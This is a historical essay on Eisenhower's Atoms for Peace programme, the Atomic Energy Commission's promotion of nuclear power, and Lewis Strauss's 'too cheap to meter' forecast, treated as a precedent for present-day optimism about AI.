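# Atoms for Peace and the nuclear optimism of the 1950s as a precedent for optimism about AI

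## What was hoped from atomic energy before 1953, and who controlled it

President Dwight D. Eisenhower presented Atoms for Peace, his proposal to share civilian nuclear technology with the rest of the world, to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The name also covers the American programme of publicity, training and reactor exports that followed. Its promoters promised cheap electricity, cures for disease and an end to poverty. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that made the country's nuclear weapons from 1947 to 1975, also promoted civilian nuclear energy and, from 1954, regulated it.

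Some people who build artificial intelligence now promise abundance in similar terms, with intelligence rather than energy becoming nearly free. The atomic episode is a useful precedent because its outcome is known and many of the government's internal papers are now public. Officials in the 1950s knew a fair amount about reactor accidents, fallout and the spread of weapons when they made their promises. Did their optimism hinder efforts to control those dangers, and if so, does the same reasoning apply to AI?

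### Fission, reactors and plutonium

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, which releases a large amount of energy. It can happen when a nucleus absorbs a neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, and becomes unstable. As the nucleus splits, it releases two or three more neutrons. If at least one of them splits another nucleus, and so on, the process sustains itself and is called a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first one in 1942. In a bomb the reaction multiplies in a tiny fraction of a second, while in a reactor the operators hold it steady.

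A nuclear reactor has a few standard parts. Rods of uranium fuel stand in a regular pattern inside a vessel. A moderator, often water or graphite, sits between them and slows the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. Control rods absorb neutrons, and pushing them in stops the reaction. A coolant flows past the fuel, carries the heat away and makes steam for a turbine. *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), puts the heat from splitting every atom in one pound of uranium-235 at about ten million kilowatt-hours, which explains a good deal of the excitement about atomic energy. Much of the danger comes from the fragments that fission leaves behind. Many are intensely radioactive, and designers have to keep them inside the plant even when something goes wrong.

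Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, an isotope (a form of the element with its own atomic weight) that does not readily split. Less than one percent is the lighter uranium-235, which does. Enrichment means raising that share. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the wartime bomb project turned uranium into a gas and forced it through a series of hundreds of porous barriers. Molecules carrying uranium-235 move slightly faster and get through slightly more often, so each stage raises the share a little. The same process can produce reactor fuel or, if continued, bomb material. Specialists call uranium highly enriched when at least 20 percent of it is uranium-235.

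The other way to get material for a bomb is to make plutonium in a reactor. Uranium-238 in the fuel captures neutrons and turns into plutonium-239, which splits easily, and chemists can then extract the plutonium from the used fuel. The wartime reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, were built to make plutonium, and water from the Columbia River carried off their unwanted heat. A power station uses the heat to generate electricity, but its reactor also makes plutonium.

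The earliest commercial plans for peaceful atomic power in the United States relied on selling plutonium to the weapons programme. In the summer of 1950 Charles A. Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to build, at his firm's expense, reactors that would produce both electricity and plutonium. Mazuzan and Walker explain that he did not expect atomic power to compete on price but thought plutonium sales to the government would make up the difference. Detroit Edison and Dow Chemical made a similar proposal that autumn.

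Thomas also knew the danger of atomic weapons spreading. Four years earlier he had sat on a State Department panel under David Lilienthal, then head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the panel argued that no country could keep a monopoly of these weapons, because the basic science was known around the world and a bomb requires the same industry that nations build to raise their standard of living. The panel proposed an international agency that would run the dangerous activities itself, since one that only policed national programmes would offer little security. This official warning about proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons or the means to make them to more states, came in March 1946, more than seven years before Eisenhower's speech.

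### Hope and fear after Hiroshima

People hoped for power from the atom before the bomb existed. Badash (1986) traced talk of harnessing atomic energy to experiments that the physicist Ernest Rutherford published in 1919, though Rutherford later dismissed the idea as "moonshine". The atomic bombings of August 1945 made it hard to dismiss. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming foresaw "greater freedom from toil, from hunger, and from disease". *Newsweek* listed possible uses in aircraft, rockets and cars, in small power plants for single homes, and in tiny generators wired into clothing to keep the wearer cool in summer and warm in winter.

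Hope for atomic energy and fear of it appeared at the same time, often in the same people. "Atomic power can cure as well as kill," the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg told a Senate committee in December 1945. A month earlier, *Life* magazine had printed "The 36-Hour War", with drawings of a mushroom cloud over Washington and of the stone lions of the New York Public Library amid the city's rubble. In a fund-raising letter of 11 December 1946, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023), Albert Einstein asked for money to teach citizens the facts about atomic energy. He thought the world would be safe only if all nations accepted control and pursued peaceful development. *The Nuclear Age in Popular Media* (van Lente, 2012), a comparison of illustrated magazines in eight countries, describes the same opposed visions of utopia and annihilation outside the United States.

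President Harry Truman expressed hope in public and worry in private. On 3 October 1945 he told Congress that atomic energy might someday prove more revolutionary than the wheel. He had written in his diary that July, on the day he learned of the first successful bomb test, that "machines are ahead of morals by some centuries".

The press helped spread the hopeful view of atomic energy. The *New York Times* reporter William Laurence had been the bomb project's official chronicler, and the historian Michael Gordin told Undark (2017) that Laurence's "science-driven utopianism" shaped even the language of people who disagreed with him. The government also promoted the hopeful view. The historian Paul Boyer found that a campaign for the "peaceful atom" was well under way in the late 1940s, years before Eisenhower gave the idea its official form.

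Lilienthal was the chief spokesman for this optimism. On 28 October 1946, in *On the Future of Atomic Energy*, Lilienthal (1946) granted that most people thought of atomic energy as a destructive force, but called it "one of the most magnificent discoveries of all time". He continued to promote this view during his three years as the AEC's first chairman. According to Boyer (1998), in *Fallout*, the agency prepared booklets, films, exhibitions and school materials, and its Brookhaven laboratory on Long Island sent two exhibits on tour. In June 1947 CBS radio broadcast an hour-long programme, "The Sunny Side of the Atom", which a publicist described as a counter to the "scare" approach. In the summer of 1948 New York's Central Park hosted "Man and the Atom", a month-long show sponsored by the AEC, a committee of service organisations, and General Electric and Westinghouse, the agency's main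 contractors for nuclear power. In a high-school study unit published that year, the National Education Association told pupils that many of them would live to be a hundred and that nobody would need to work long hours.

The slogan "Atoms for Peace" was already in use before 1953. In February 1950, two weeks after deciding to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, Truman agreed with Lilienthal that it was just the theme the country needed, according to Lilienthal's diary. The Harvard Crimson's *Lilienthal Calls for Optimism, Hits Fear in Speech on Atomic Energy* reported that the next month Lilienthal, by then out of office, told about 1,800 people in Boston's Symphony Hall that he wanted no part in the "Cult of Doom".

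Boyer thinks the campaign worked. He cites a 1948 Gallup poll in which 61 percent of college-educated Americans expected atomic energy to do more good than harm in the long run. This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the figure covers only the most educated group and comes without an earlier one to show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. Mazuzan and Walker are more cautious, writing that the hopeful projections balanced the fearful images but did not overshadow them. Public dread of the bomb did fade by 1950, as Boyer wrote in a passage quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1985), but he attributes that partly to acceptance of an arms race with the Soviet Union, which a travelling exhibit cannot explain.

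Boyer's evidence about motive is stronger. In *By the bomb's early light*, his study of the years from 1945 to 1950, he put the chapters on atomic utopias under the heading "Anodyne to Terror", meaning that the visions eased people's fear. According to Boyer, Lilienthal believed that turning people's thoughts away from the bomb was a social achievement in itself, whatever the real prospects for atomic power. Lilienthal himself told the Economics Club of Detroit in October 1947 that atomic power lay far in the future.

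### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Truman signed the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946) on 1 August that year, after almost a year of argument about whether the military or civilians should control atomic energy. The Act gave control to civilians, with a committee of officers to advise them on weapons. Its opening declaration states that the effect of civilian atomic energy on society could not yet be determined, and that any legislation would need revision. It then lists the hopes for atomic energy (public welfare, a higher standard of living, free enterprise, world peace) and makes them all subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security".

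The rest of the Act followed from that ranking. The AEC, run by five commissioners whom the president appointed, owned all fissionable material in the country, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release energy through a chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Nobody could export the material. Congress also created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered the design of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, so a physicist with a new idea for a power reactor could not freely publish it.

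In practice, nearly all resources went to weapons. Uranium was scarce, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The AEC's reactor plan of late 1948 consisted of five research projects, including a submarine engine but no commercial power station. Private companies still took part, because the agency kept the wartime practice of hiring contractors. Union Carbide ran Oak Ridge's enrichment plant and General Electric ran Hanford.

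The Act contained few details about safety. It barred the AEC from supplying fissionable material to anyone who failed to observe such safety standards "as may be established by the Commission", and it required the AEC's contractors to follow the agency's safety rules and submit to inspection. So from its first day the agency had the legal power to protect people from radiation, and it decided for itself how strict to be.

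Congress oversaw the AEC through the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine senators and nine representatives. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and unlike any other joint committee of the time, it could draft legislation. Mazuzan and Walker describe it as a powerful and sometimes highly critical watchdog. But the committee also played a significant role in encouraging peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to Stanford Libraries' *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*, a guide to the committee's record from 1946 to 1977. Its members could see information that was kept from the public, and they tended to press the AEC to go faster.

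Truman defended the government monopoly in a campaign speech on 14 October 1948, accusing his Republican opponent of wanting private exploitation of an asset that belonged to the people (Truman Library, 1948). Lilienthal came to oppose the monopoly, and in June 1950 he complained in *Collier's* that no Soviet industry was more completely state-owned than atomic energy was in the United States. In January 1951 the AEC began letting selected companies study its secret reactor data. By the autumn of 1952 the Joint Committee's staff had compiled four hundred pages on atomic power and private enterprise, including an informal poll that showed strong interest from business. Congress replaced the Act in 1954.

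### What to look for in each case

The main cases are Eisenhower's speech and its publicity, the promise of cheap power, an accident study, fallout, medical isotopes and reactor exports. Each case covers what the promoters promised, when someone inside government documented the hazard, when the first binding rule or independent check arrived, and what event prompted it. "Delay" means the time between the documented warning and that rule or check. A check is independent if the people who make it can see the evidence and do not answer to the agency running the programme.

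The number of months between a warning and a rule doesn't show whether the rule will last. The State Department panel warned about the spread of weapons in March 1946, and by August Congress had banned the export of fissionable material in that year's Atomic Energy Act, a delay of under five months. But Congress was mostly protecting an American monopoly, and after 1953 the government relaxed the ban to send reactors and fuel abroad.

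People could make three different claims about the effects of optimism, and each needs different evidence. The mildest is that it shaped public attention, so that citizens thought about cancer cures when they might have thought about fallout. Newspapers, exhibitions and polls are relevant evidence, including Boyer's material from the late 1940s. A stronger claim is that optimism shaped official attention, so that the AEC put its staff and money into promotion and neglected hazards it knew of. Only budgets, minutes and internal memoranda can show that. The claim that matters most for policy is that optimism delayed the rules. It is by far the hardest to establish, because it requires some reason to think that less hopeful officials would have acted sooner.

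The 1946 Act suggests two reasons other than optimism why officials might have been slow to act on atomic hazards. Secrecy could hide a hazard from the people who would have demanded a rule, and the priority given to weapons could make officials unwilling to stop a test, whether or not they expected atomic energy to bring abundance. Officials may also have been unaware of the danger. The best evidence that optimism caused delay would be records showing that officials understood the danger, had the power to act, and held off to protect the promise of atomic energy.

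## Eisenhower's 1953 speech and the campaign that followed

Eisenhower's speech grew out of an effort to tell Americans how dangerous the arms race had become. In April 1952 the State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The panel initially tried to persuade the government to postpone its first hydrogen-bomb test, but failed. It delivered its final report in January 1953, the month Eisenhower took office.

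### From candour to hope

Lilienthal's panel had worried in 1946 about any country having atomic weapons, but by 1953 officials were worrying about how many the Soviet Union had. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, traces this change to NSC 68, a National Security Council strategy paper from April 1950. Its planners assumed that the Soviet Union would attack once it could destroy 100 of America's top cities, and that about half of its bombs would reach their targets. It would therefore need 200 bombs, which they expected it to have by mid-1954.

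Oppenheimer's panel was less sure of the date but accepted the reasoning. It thought the Soviet Union might be able to wreck the American economy beyond recovery with as few as 600 bombs, a number it could reach in a few years, and that existing American air defences would be lucky to stop one attacker in five. The panel therefore wanted limits on stockpiles and bomber fleets, so that neither side would have to fear a sudden knockout. It also wanted a way to check those limits that did not depend on intrusive inspection, since the Soviets had already rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Finally, it urged the government to be more open with the public about nuclear arms.

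Eisenhower needed little persuading that nuclear weapons were dangerous. A week after his election, Roy Snapp, secretary of the Atomic Energy Commission, met him at a golf club in Georgia, carrying a gun and a memorandum that he was to burn afterwards. According to *Atoms for Peace* (2014), an article in the history-of-science magazine *Distillations*, Snapp told him that the hydrogen-bomb test on 1 November had succeeded. The explosion had equalled ten million tons of TNT and vaporised the island where it took place. Eisenhower accepted that the country had to have nuclear weapons, but he saw no reason to build enough of them "to destroy everything".

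As president, Eisenhower ordered a series of speeches, called Operation Candor, to give the public the nuclear facts. C. D. Jackson, a former publisher of *Fortune* who advised him on psychological warfare, led the work. Jackson had help from Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street banker who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in the summer of 1953 and later made the best-known forecast of cheap atomic power. NuclearPolicy101 counts Eisenhower's "Chance for Peace" address of 16 April 1953 as the first of the series, although it proposed international control of atomic energy only in general terms.

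The later drafts, which Eisenhower never delivered, described a Soviet nuclear attack and then the American reply, so White House staff called them the "Bang! Bang!" papers. Jackson and others found them too grim, and Mazuzan and Walker report that the president did too. He wanted a speech that would explain the horror of nuclear war and also offer hope.

Work on Candor continued through the summer. The Eisenhower Presidential Library lists a memorandum on the project dated 22 July and another, on Candor and the Soviet hydrogen bomb, dated 10 August. On 12 August the Soviet Union tested a weapon with a yield of 0.4 megatons, about twenty times that of its first bomb. The test made Eisenhower more determined to speak, but it also made a purely frightening speech harder to give, because he would have had to tell Americans that they were in more danger than before and that he had no remedy.

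### A bank for bomb material

Eisenhower came up with the remedy himself. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give some of their fissionable material to an international pool, which would lend or distribute it for civilian use. NuclearPolicy101 dates the idea to August. On 10 September Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, passed it on to Jackson and Strauss, and remarked that the amount could be one the United States could easily spare but the Soviet Union would find hard to match.

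Eisenhower understood this advantage. Two days after the speech, he wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. In a hypothetical case, one side has enough material for 1,000 bombs and the other has enough for 100. If they gave up 150 and 50 bombs' worth, they would have 850 and 50 left, and the stronger side's lead would grow from ten to one to seventeen to one. The weaker side would also be further from the number it needed for a knockout blow. Eisenhower and his staff called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor" because it might limit the Soviet arsenal without asking Moscow to admit inspectors.

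In the *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (Strauss, 1953), written on 17 September, Strauss advised that the idea deserved study but was impractical for the time being, because the United States did not know what the Soviets had or how fast they could produce more. He suggested protecting the pooled material from theft by dissolving it in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker of the solution to make one bomb. But he warned that hydrogen bombs need much less fissionable material for the same explosive power, so the pool would do little to delay a Soviet knockout blow once Moscow had perfected them.

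Nearly three months before the speech, Eisenhower's chief adviser on atomic matters told him that its effect on the arms race would probably be small. That warning makes it harder to see the fuel bank mainly as a disarmament plan. Eisenhower went ahead anyway, and by 28 November his staff were on their fifth version, the *Draft of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" Address to the United Nations* (Eisenhower, 1953), a top-secret text covered in handwritten changes.

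### What the speech said

Eisenhower spoke for about twenty minutes on 8 December. Much of his *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1953) still resembles Operation Candor. He told the delegates that the United States had set off 42 test explosions since its first one in 1945, and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the earliest ones. He said the American stockpile had many times the explosive power of every bomb and shell of the Second World War, but did not say how many weapons it contained. He warned that no amount of spending on defence could make cities safe, and that the knowledge of how to build these weapons would spread to other countries, possibly to all of them.

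Eisenhower said that stopping there would mean accepting that "two atomic colossi are doomed malevolently to eye each other". He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an International Atomic Energy Agency under the United Nations. The agency would store and guard the material, but its more important task would be to allot it to peaceful purposes. Experts would apply atomic energy to farming and medicine, with the special aim of bringing "abundant electrical energy" to parts of the world short of power.

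Eisenhower promised to submit to Congress any plan that would give researchers everywhere the material they needed, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, open a new channel for talks, and "allow all peoples of all nations to see" that the great powers cared about human aspirations before armaments. The last aim concerned what people would believe about the great powers, so the public text alone was enough to show that the speech was partly about impressions.

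Eisenhower told the General Assembly that peaceful power from the atom was "no dream of the future" and that the capability was already here. The claim had some basis, since the Navy's land-based prototype of a submarine reactor had generated power in May. But no civilian atomic power station existed, and Mazuzan and Walker note that private industry was unwilling to pay for even the demonstration plant that the AEC was then planning at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Eisenhower nevertheless asked who could doubt that scientists with enough material would soon make atomic power universal, efficient and economic. He may have been much less certain than he sounded. According to NuclearPolicy101, he was not sure that economical nuclear power was possible at all, and thought it was probably at least a decade away.

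Every danger Eisenhower described in the speech was a danger of war. He did not mention reactor accidents, radioactive waste or radiation from weapons tests. The only risk he mentioned for the material set aside for peaceful use was surprise seizure, which he expected scientists to prevent. He did not discuss the plutonium that power reactors make, and NuclearPolicy101 faults him and Strauss for not considering how to stop countries from diverting it. A more careful planning paper in the U.S. State Department's files concluded that research and medicine would need too little material to be a serious military risk, but that common use of atomic power would leave substantial amounts of fissionable material in many parts of the world.

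Eisenhower also presented the lack of inspection as a "great virtue" of his plan, because governments could begin without the suspicion that any worldwide inspection system would cause. The Lilienthal panel, by contrast, had rejected inspection alone because it wanted stronger control. Optimism can explain only part of the retreat from the panel's position. Seven years of deadlock had given Eisenhower a practical reason to ask for less, and he might have done so even if he had expected nothing from atomic power.

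### Selling the peaceful atom

The delegates applauded the speech. The Soviet Union took longer to respond and never accepted the disarmament half of the offer, so the fuel bank did little to reduce nuclear arsenals. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957, came to mainly promote and inspect civilian programmes. The publicity started immediately. Jackson's papers contain a chronology of Soviet-bloc reactions dated 14 December and an outline for a broadcast programme dated 16 December. In a memorandum to Jackson on 31 December 1953, Eisenhower agreed to begin carrying out Jackson's recommendations if Strauss and the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had no objection.

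The United States Information Agency, set up in August 1953 to explain American policy to foreigners, ran most of the campaign abroad. It sent out films, pamphlets and travelling exhibitions. Companies joined the campaign too. General Dynamics, which built the first nuclear submarine, had its art director design a series of Atoms for Peace posters in 1955 and 1956.

Japan was the hardest country to persuade. In March 1954 an American hydrogen-bomb test, Bravo, dropped radioactive debris on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and millions of Japanese signed petitions against the bomb. That September Thomas Murray, an AEC commissioner, proposed building a power reactor in Japan as "a dramatic and Christian gesture" that would help people rise above the memory of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Early in 1955 Congressman Sidney Yates of Illinois suggested building one in Hiroshima.

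Nobody built that reactor, but the exhibition opened in Tokyo in November 1955 with the support of the *Yomiuri* newspaper and drew more than 350,000 visitors in six weeks. It then toured the country. From late May to mid-June 1956 it occupied the Peace Memorial Museum in Hiroshima, whose staff moved out the relics of the bombing to make room for it, and about 110,000 people came. They could watch mechanical hands of the kind that technicians use to handle radioactive material from behind a shield. For those weeks, hopeful displays literally replaced evidence of harm, although the relics went back afterwards and visitors in Hiroshima already knew what an atomic bomb does.

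The main event for scientists and governments was the International Conference on the Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy, which the United Nations held in Geneva in August 1955 at the suggestion of the United States. Some 1,400 delegates from 73 countries heard or received about a thousand papers, many on work that had been secret until then. The Americans brought a working reactor, which engineers at Oak Ridge had built and the Air Force had flown to Switzerland. It stood at the bottom of a deep pool of water that cooled the fuel and shielded the public, so visitors could lean over the rail and see the blue glow that fast particles from the core give off in water. The Swiss government bought the reactor when the conference closed.

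French scientists may have made the more consequential contribution. NuclearPolicy101 says they shared everything they knew about extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials were still pleased with the Geneva conference. In a government review from the period, now in an archive kept by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, they conceded that hopes of progress on disarmament had not come true, but called the conference very successful. They credited its success to American technical information and to some cooperation from the Soviets, "though probably not from the same motives".

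Walt Disney brought the message to Americans on 23 January 1957, when his weekly ABC television programme showed "Our Friend the Atom", which his studio had made with help from the Navy and General Dynamics. The presenter, the physicist Heinz Haber, began with the *Arabian Nights* tale of a fisherman who lets a murderous genie out of a bottle and then tricks it into serving him. He explained atoms, demonstrated a chain reaction with a floor covered in mousetraps and table-tennis balls, and finished with three wishes for the atomic genie to grant: power, food and health, and peace.

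Haber did show viewers that the atom was dangerous, but in his story people had already faced the danger by the time the wishes came, and they only had to choose well. Reactor engineers, by contrast, were telling each other in the same years that the danger was a permanent property of the machine and that somebody had to design against it every day.

### What the polls measured

The most striking figures on public opinion during the campaign come from Japan. The historian Peter Kuznick has cited a classified American report that found 70 percent of Japanese equated "atom" with "harmful" in 1956, and only 30 percent did so in 1958. Unlike Boyer's Gallup figure from 1948, these figures allow a comparison over time, but they don't isolate the exhibition's effect. Japanese newspapers and politicians were running their own campaign for atomic power at the time, the country had little fuel of its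 own, and the panic over contaminated fish was receding. The respondents were also reacting to a word, and a person can stop associating "atom" with harm while remaining strongly opposed to nuclear weapons, as a great many Japanese did.

In a U.S. poll of February 1956, a little over two years after the speech, 69 percent of respondents said they would have no fear of an atomic power plant in their own community, while 20 percent said they would be afraid. We can't tell from this whether the speech made the peaceful atom popular, because pollsters had not put the same question to a comparable group in 1953. No large civilian plant was yet running in the country, and the government had not published an estimate of what a serious accident could do, so most respondents were probably expressing trust in whoever would run the plant rather than a judgment that the danger was small.

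But public attention to fallout, the radioactive debris from nuclear explosions, grew quickly while the hopeful campaign was at its height. In the spring of 1955, only about one American in six could tell Gallup what the word meant. By the spring of 1957, a few months after Disney's programme, about half thought fallout was a real danger. In *Notes on Atoms for Peace and War* (Touran, 2019), which discusses the official history of the AEC, the engineer Nick Touran similarly observes that the government's efforts to build a peaceful nuclear industry coincided with growing public understanding of the dangers of fallout.

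So the mildest claim about optimism, that it drew people's attention away from danger, needs some qualification. The campaign may have helped people keep nuclear weapons and nuclear power separate in their minds, so that fear of bombs and fallout did not spread to power stations. The polls are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because no pollster of the time seems to have asked the same people about both subjects before and after they saw an exhibition or a film.

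### The dispute over motives

Historians disagree about whether Eisenhower meant what he said at the United Nations. Those who see the speech as propaganda can cite his biographer Peter Lyon, quoted in Glick-Unterman's *Atomizing Iran*, who judged that as psychological warfare "it was an unmixed triumph". Martin Medhurst, who studies political rhetoric, analysed the wording in a 1987 article and concluded that the speechwriters had designed it to sound conciliatory while putting the Soviet Union at a disadvantage whichever way it answered. If Moscow accepted, it would give up scarce material, and if it refused, poorer countries would see it turning down a gift to them.

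Ira Chernus and Kenneth Osgood focus more on the effect on friendly audiences. In *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace* (2002), Chernus argues that the president needed to manage the fear of nuclear war so that Americans and their allies would keep supporting a long and expensive Cold War. Osgood's *Total Cold War* (2006) treats the exhibitions and films as one coordinated campaign to make people comfortable with the nuclear age while the United States built up its arsenal, which grew from about 1,000 weapons to about 22,000 under Eisenhower. Five weeks before the speech, he had approved a policy under which the United States would treat nuclear weapons in a war "as available for use as other munitions".

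Distillations reports that Eisenhower worried that people would come to see atomic bombs as just another conventional weapon. But Glick-Unterman quotes a note, which was supposed to be destroyed, of his conversation with Churchill in Bermuda, where he met the British and French leaders just before he flew to New York. According to the note, Eisenhower said that atomic weapons were coming to count as a proper part of conventional armament and that he thought this "a sound concept". His views may have shifted over the year, or he may have told different people different things. Either way, it is difficult to read the speech as the work of a man who wanted to get rid of these weapons.

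John Krige argues in a 2006 article that the United States also shared atomic science to gain intelligence, a motive that had little to do with public opinion. Soviet physicists who gave papers at Geneva revealed how good they were and what they were working on, and countries that trained their scientists in American laboratories, on American reactors, were easier to watch and influence. On this account, the openness was still real and useful to both sides.

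Richard Hewlett and Jack Holl, who wrote the AEC's official history of these years, give Eisenhower more credit. They describe a president who was appalled by the hydrogen bomb and looked for a small step that both sides might take. Mazuzan and Walker call the speech "partly propaganda" and say that Eisenhower privately admitted the plan favoured the United States, but they also find in it "a sincere urge" to use atomic energy to benefit the world. Both books came out of government history offices, which is a reason for some caution, although Mazuzan and Walker state that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission placed no restrictions on their conclusions.

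The evidence suggests that Eisenhower had mixed motives. He asked Strauss how to protect the pooled material from theft, which he would not have needed to do if he had wanted only propaganda, and in February 1954 he asked Congress to change the law so that the United States could share its technology. But he also kept building bombs, and when Dulles defended the programme before Congress in 1956, he said its main attraction was that it would help to keep the Soviets from acquiring enough material for "a completely devastating attack". That made the spread of weapons to new countries a secondary concern.

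Whether optimism delayed control depends less on the president's sincerity than it might seem. Both camps agree that he wanted people to be less afraid, and he told the General Assembly that he wanted fear of atomic energy to start fading sooner among both the public and governments. A sincere believer in the peaceful atom and someone using it as a distraction could both find an alarming safety report unwelcome.

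Competition with other countries gave officials another reason to hurry, whether or not they believed atomic power would bring abundance. Chet Holifield, a member of the Joint Committee, warned in 1953 that the Soviets would gain an "enormous psychological advantage" if they were first to put the atom to civilian use. That October, Murray spoke of a "nuclear power race" and predicted that countries short of energy would gravitate towards Moscow if the Soviets won. Britain was also making progress. After Eisenhower told the world that atomic power was already here, the AEC was under pressure to produce a power station that people could see, whatever its electricity cost.

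## The promise of electricity "too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast of what atomic electricity would cost came nine months after Eisenhower's speech. On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, told the National Association of Science Writers at its Founders' Day dinner in New York that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, by the government historian Thomas Wellock, traces the origins of the phrase. Sam Altman of OpenAI has since borrowed it for artificial intelligence.

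The event was a good place to publicize a phrase. Two weeks earlier, Corbin Allardice, staff director of the Joint Committee, told Strauss in a memorandum that the wire services, the big-city newspapers and the major magazines would all be there (Allardice, 1954, *National Association of Science Writers Address*). He wanted Strauss to consider using the evening to explain fallout.

### What Strauss said and what he meant

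Late in the talk Strauss listed what science had achieved in "15 short years", roughly the time since the discovery of fission. He mentioned the transmutation of elements, "unlimited power", and the use of tracer atoms to study living cells. He then predicted that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". They would know of great regional famines only from history. They would travel over and under the seas and through the air at great speed and with little danger, and would live far longer as disease yielded and people learned what causes ageing. He called this "the forecast for an age of peace".

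People often quote the passage in the wrong order. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Lewis Strauss*, following the next day's *New York Times* report, puts the prediction about electricity before the mention of fifteen years, so Strauss seems to promise unmetered power by about 1969. In the full text, the fifteen years refer to the past, and the only timeframe he gives for cheap electricity is the lifetime of "our children".

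Strauss also tried to separate himself from his office. He told the writers that a serious governmental body "ought not to indulge in predictions", but that as a person he felt free to make a few. The next day's newspapers were unlikely to preserve that distinction, since the reporters had come to hear the chairman of the AEC. AEC staff had also sent him suggestions for the speech.

Strauss did not say what would generate this electricity, and people argued for decades over whether he meant fission or fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. In 1954 the AEC had a secret programme to get usable power from fusion, Project Sherwood, which Strauss championed. In 1980 the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, published what Wellock considers the most thorough defence of him. Citing Strauss's son, a biographer and former AEC staff, the article argued that he had probably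 left out the power source on purpose, because he could not mention Sherwood. The argument suited the industry, since a failed forecast about fusion would not count against its fission plants. Donald Hintz, chairman of the Nuclear Energy Institute, was still making it in 2003.

Wellock checked Strauss's papers at the Herbert Hoover Presidential Library and found nothing to support the fusion story. The staff's suggestions for the speech covered the new Atomic Energy Act, Atoms for Peace, the Shippingport power station, declassification and medical isotopes. The speech dealt with the discovery of fission, uses for fission products and whether fission power could pay. The lack of any mention in the files is fairly weak evidence about a secret programme, because Strauss had good reason not to write about it.

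Strauss's public remarks soon afterwards are much stronger evidence. A few days after the dinner, on the radio broadcast of *Meet the Press*, reporters asked him about the phrase and about "commercial power from atomic piles" (an early term for reactors). Strauss didn't correct them. He said he expected his children and grandchildren to have power "too cheap to be metered", as water already was, and that the day might be "close at hand". When he revealed the fusion programme in August 1955, he called fusion power a "very long range" prospect and said he would stress the word "very".

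So Strauss almost certainly meant fission. The Forum's article also said he understood that nuclear power would not be profitable for some years, and that his vision might have to wait for his "children's, children's, children". He may have thought so in private, but that is hard to reconcile with "close at hand".

### Free fuel and the household bill

William Laurence of the *New York Times* attended the dinner and used the phrase in articles and a book. He wrote that within a decade nuclear fuel would probably be so cheap that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete.

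People in the electricity industry were less pleased. Some said politely that Strauss was too optimistic. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating, an Ohio utility, called the idea "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. *Electrical World*, a trade magazine, called it a "delusion" that would make it harder for utilities to explain their charges. It added that utilities would welcome many more customers "with a meter in each and every one".

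Laurence was writing about the price of fuel, which is only part of the price of electricity that the utilities had in mind. A reactor and its fuel replace only the boiler and coal of an ordinary power station, so customers still have to pay for the turbines, generators, transmission lines and local wires. If fuel makes up a share *s* of the bill, making it free reduces the bill to 1 − *s* of its original size, and no improvement in fuel can lower it further.

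Makhijani (2004), a critic of nuclear power, supplies figures for this calculation. If fuel were nearly free, households and small businesses would still pay 85 percent as much for electricity, and the largest industrial users would pay 60 percent as much. A household's monthly bill would fall from $10 to $8.50, and a factory's from $10,000 to $6,000.

These shares date from fifty years after the speech and may have been different in 1954, though the Cleveland executive's complaint shows that people in the business already thought fuel's share was small. Even if fuel had made up 30 percent of the household's bill, free fuel would have cut the bill only from $10 to $7, which is still well worth metering. The example also favors the reactor by assuming that it costs no more to build than the boiler it replaces. If the reactor's construction costs added $1.50 a month to the bill, the household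 in the first example would save nothing. According to Makhijani, it was already clear in the 1950s that reactors would cost far more than coal-fired boilers, and people expected uranium to be scarce.

In *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, Terzic (2018) reads Strauss more charitably, as promising unmetered electricity rather than free electricity. Meters cost money to install, maintain and read, so they are worth having only if measuring each customer's use saves the supplier more than that. New York City at the time charged households a flat rate for water instead of metering it, as Strauss, a New Yorker, would have known. Terzic assumes that nuclear fuel and other costs that vary with output make up 4 to 5 percent of the cost of generation, and that generation makes up 40 percent of a household bill. These variable costs would then be 1.6 to 2 percent of the bill, about what he assumes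 metering costs. A utility in that position might do as well to remove the meters and charge everyone the same.

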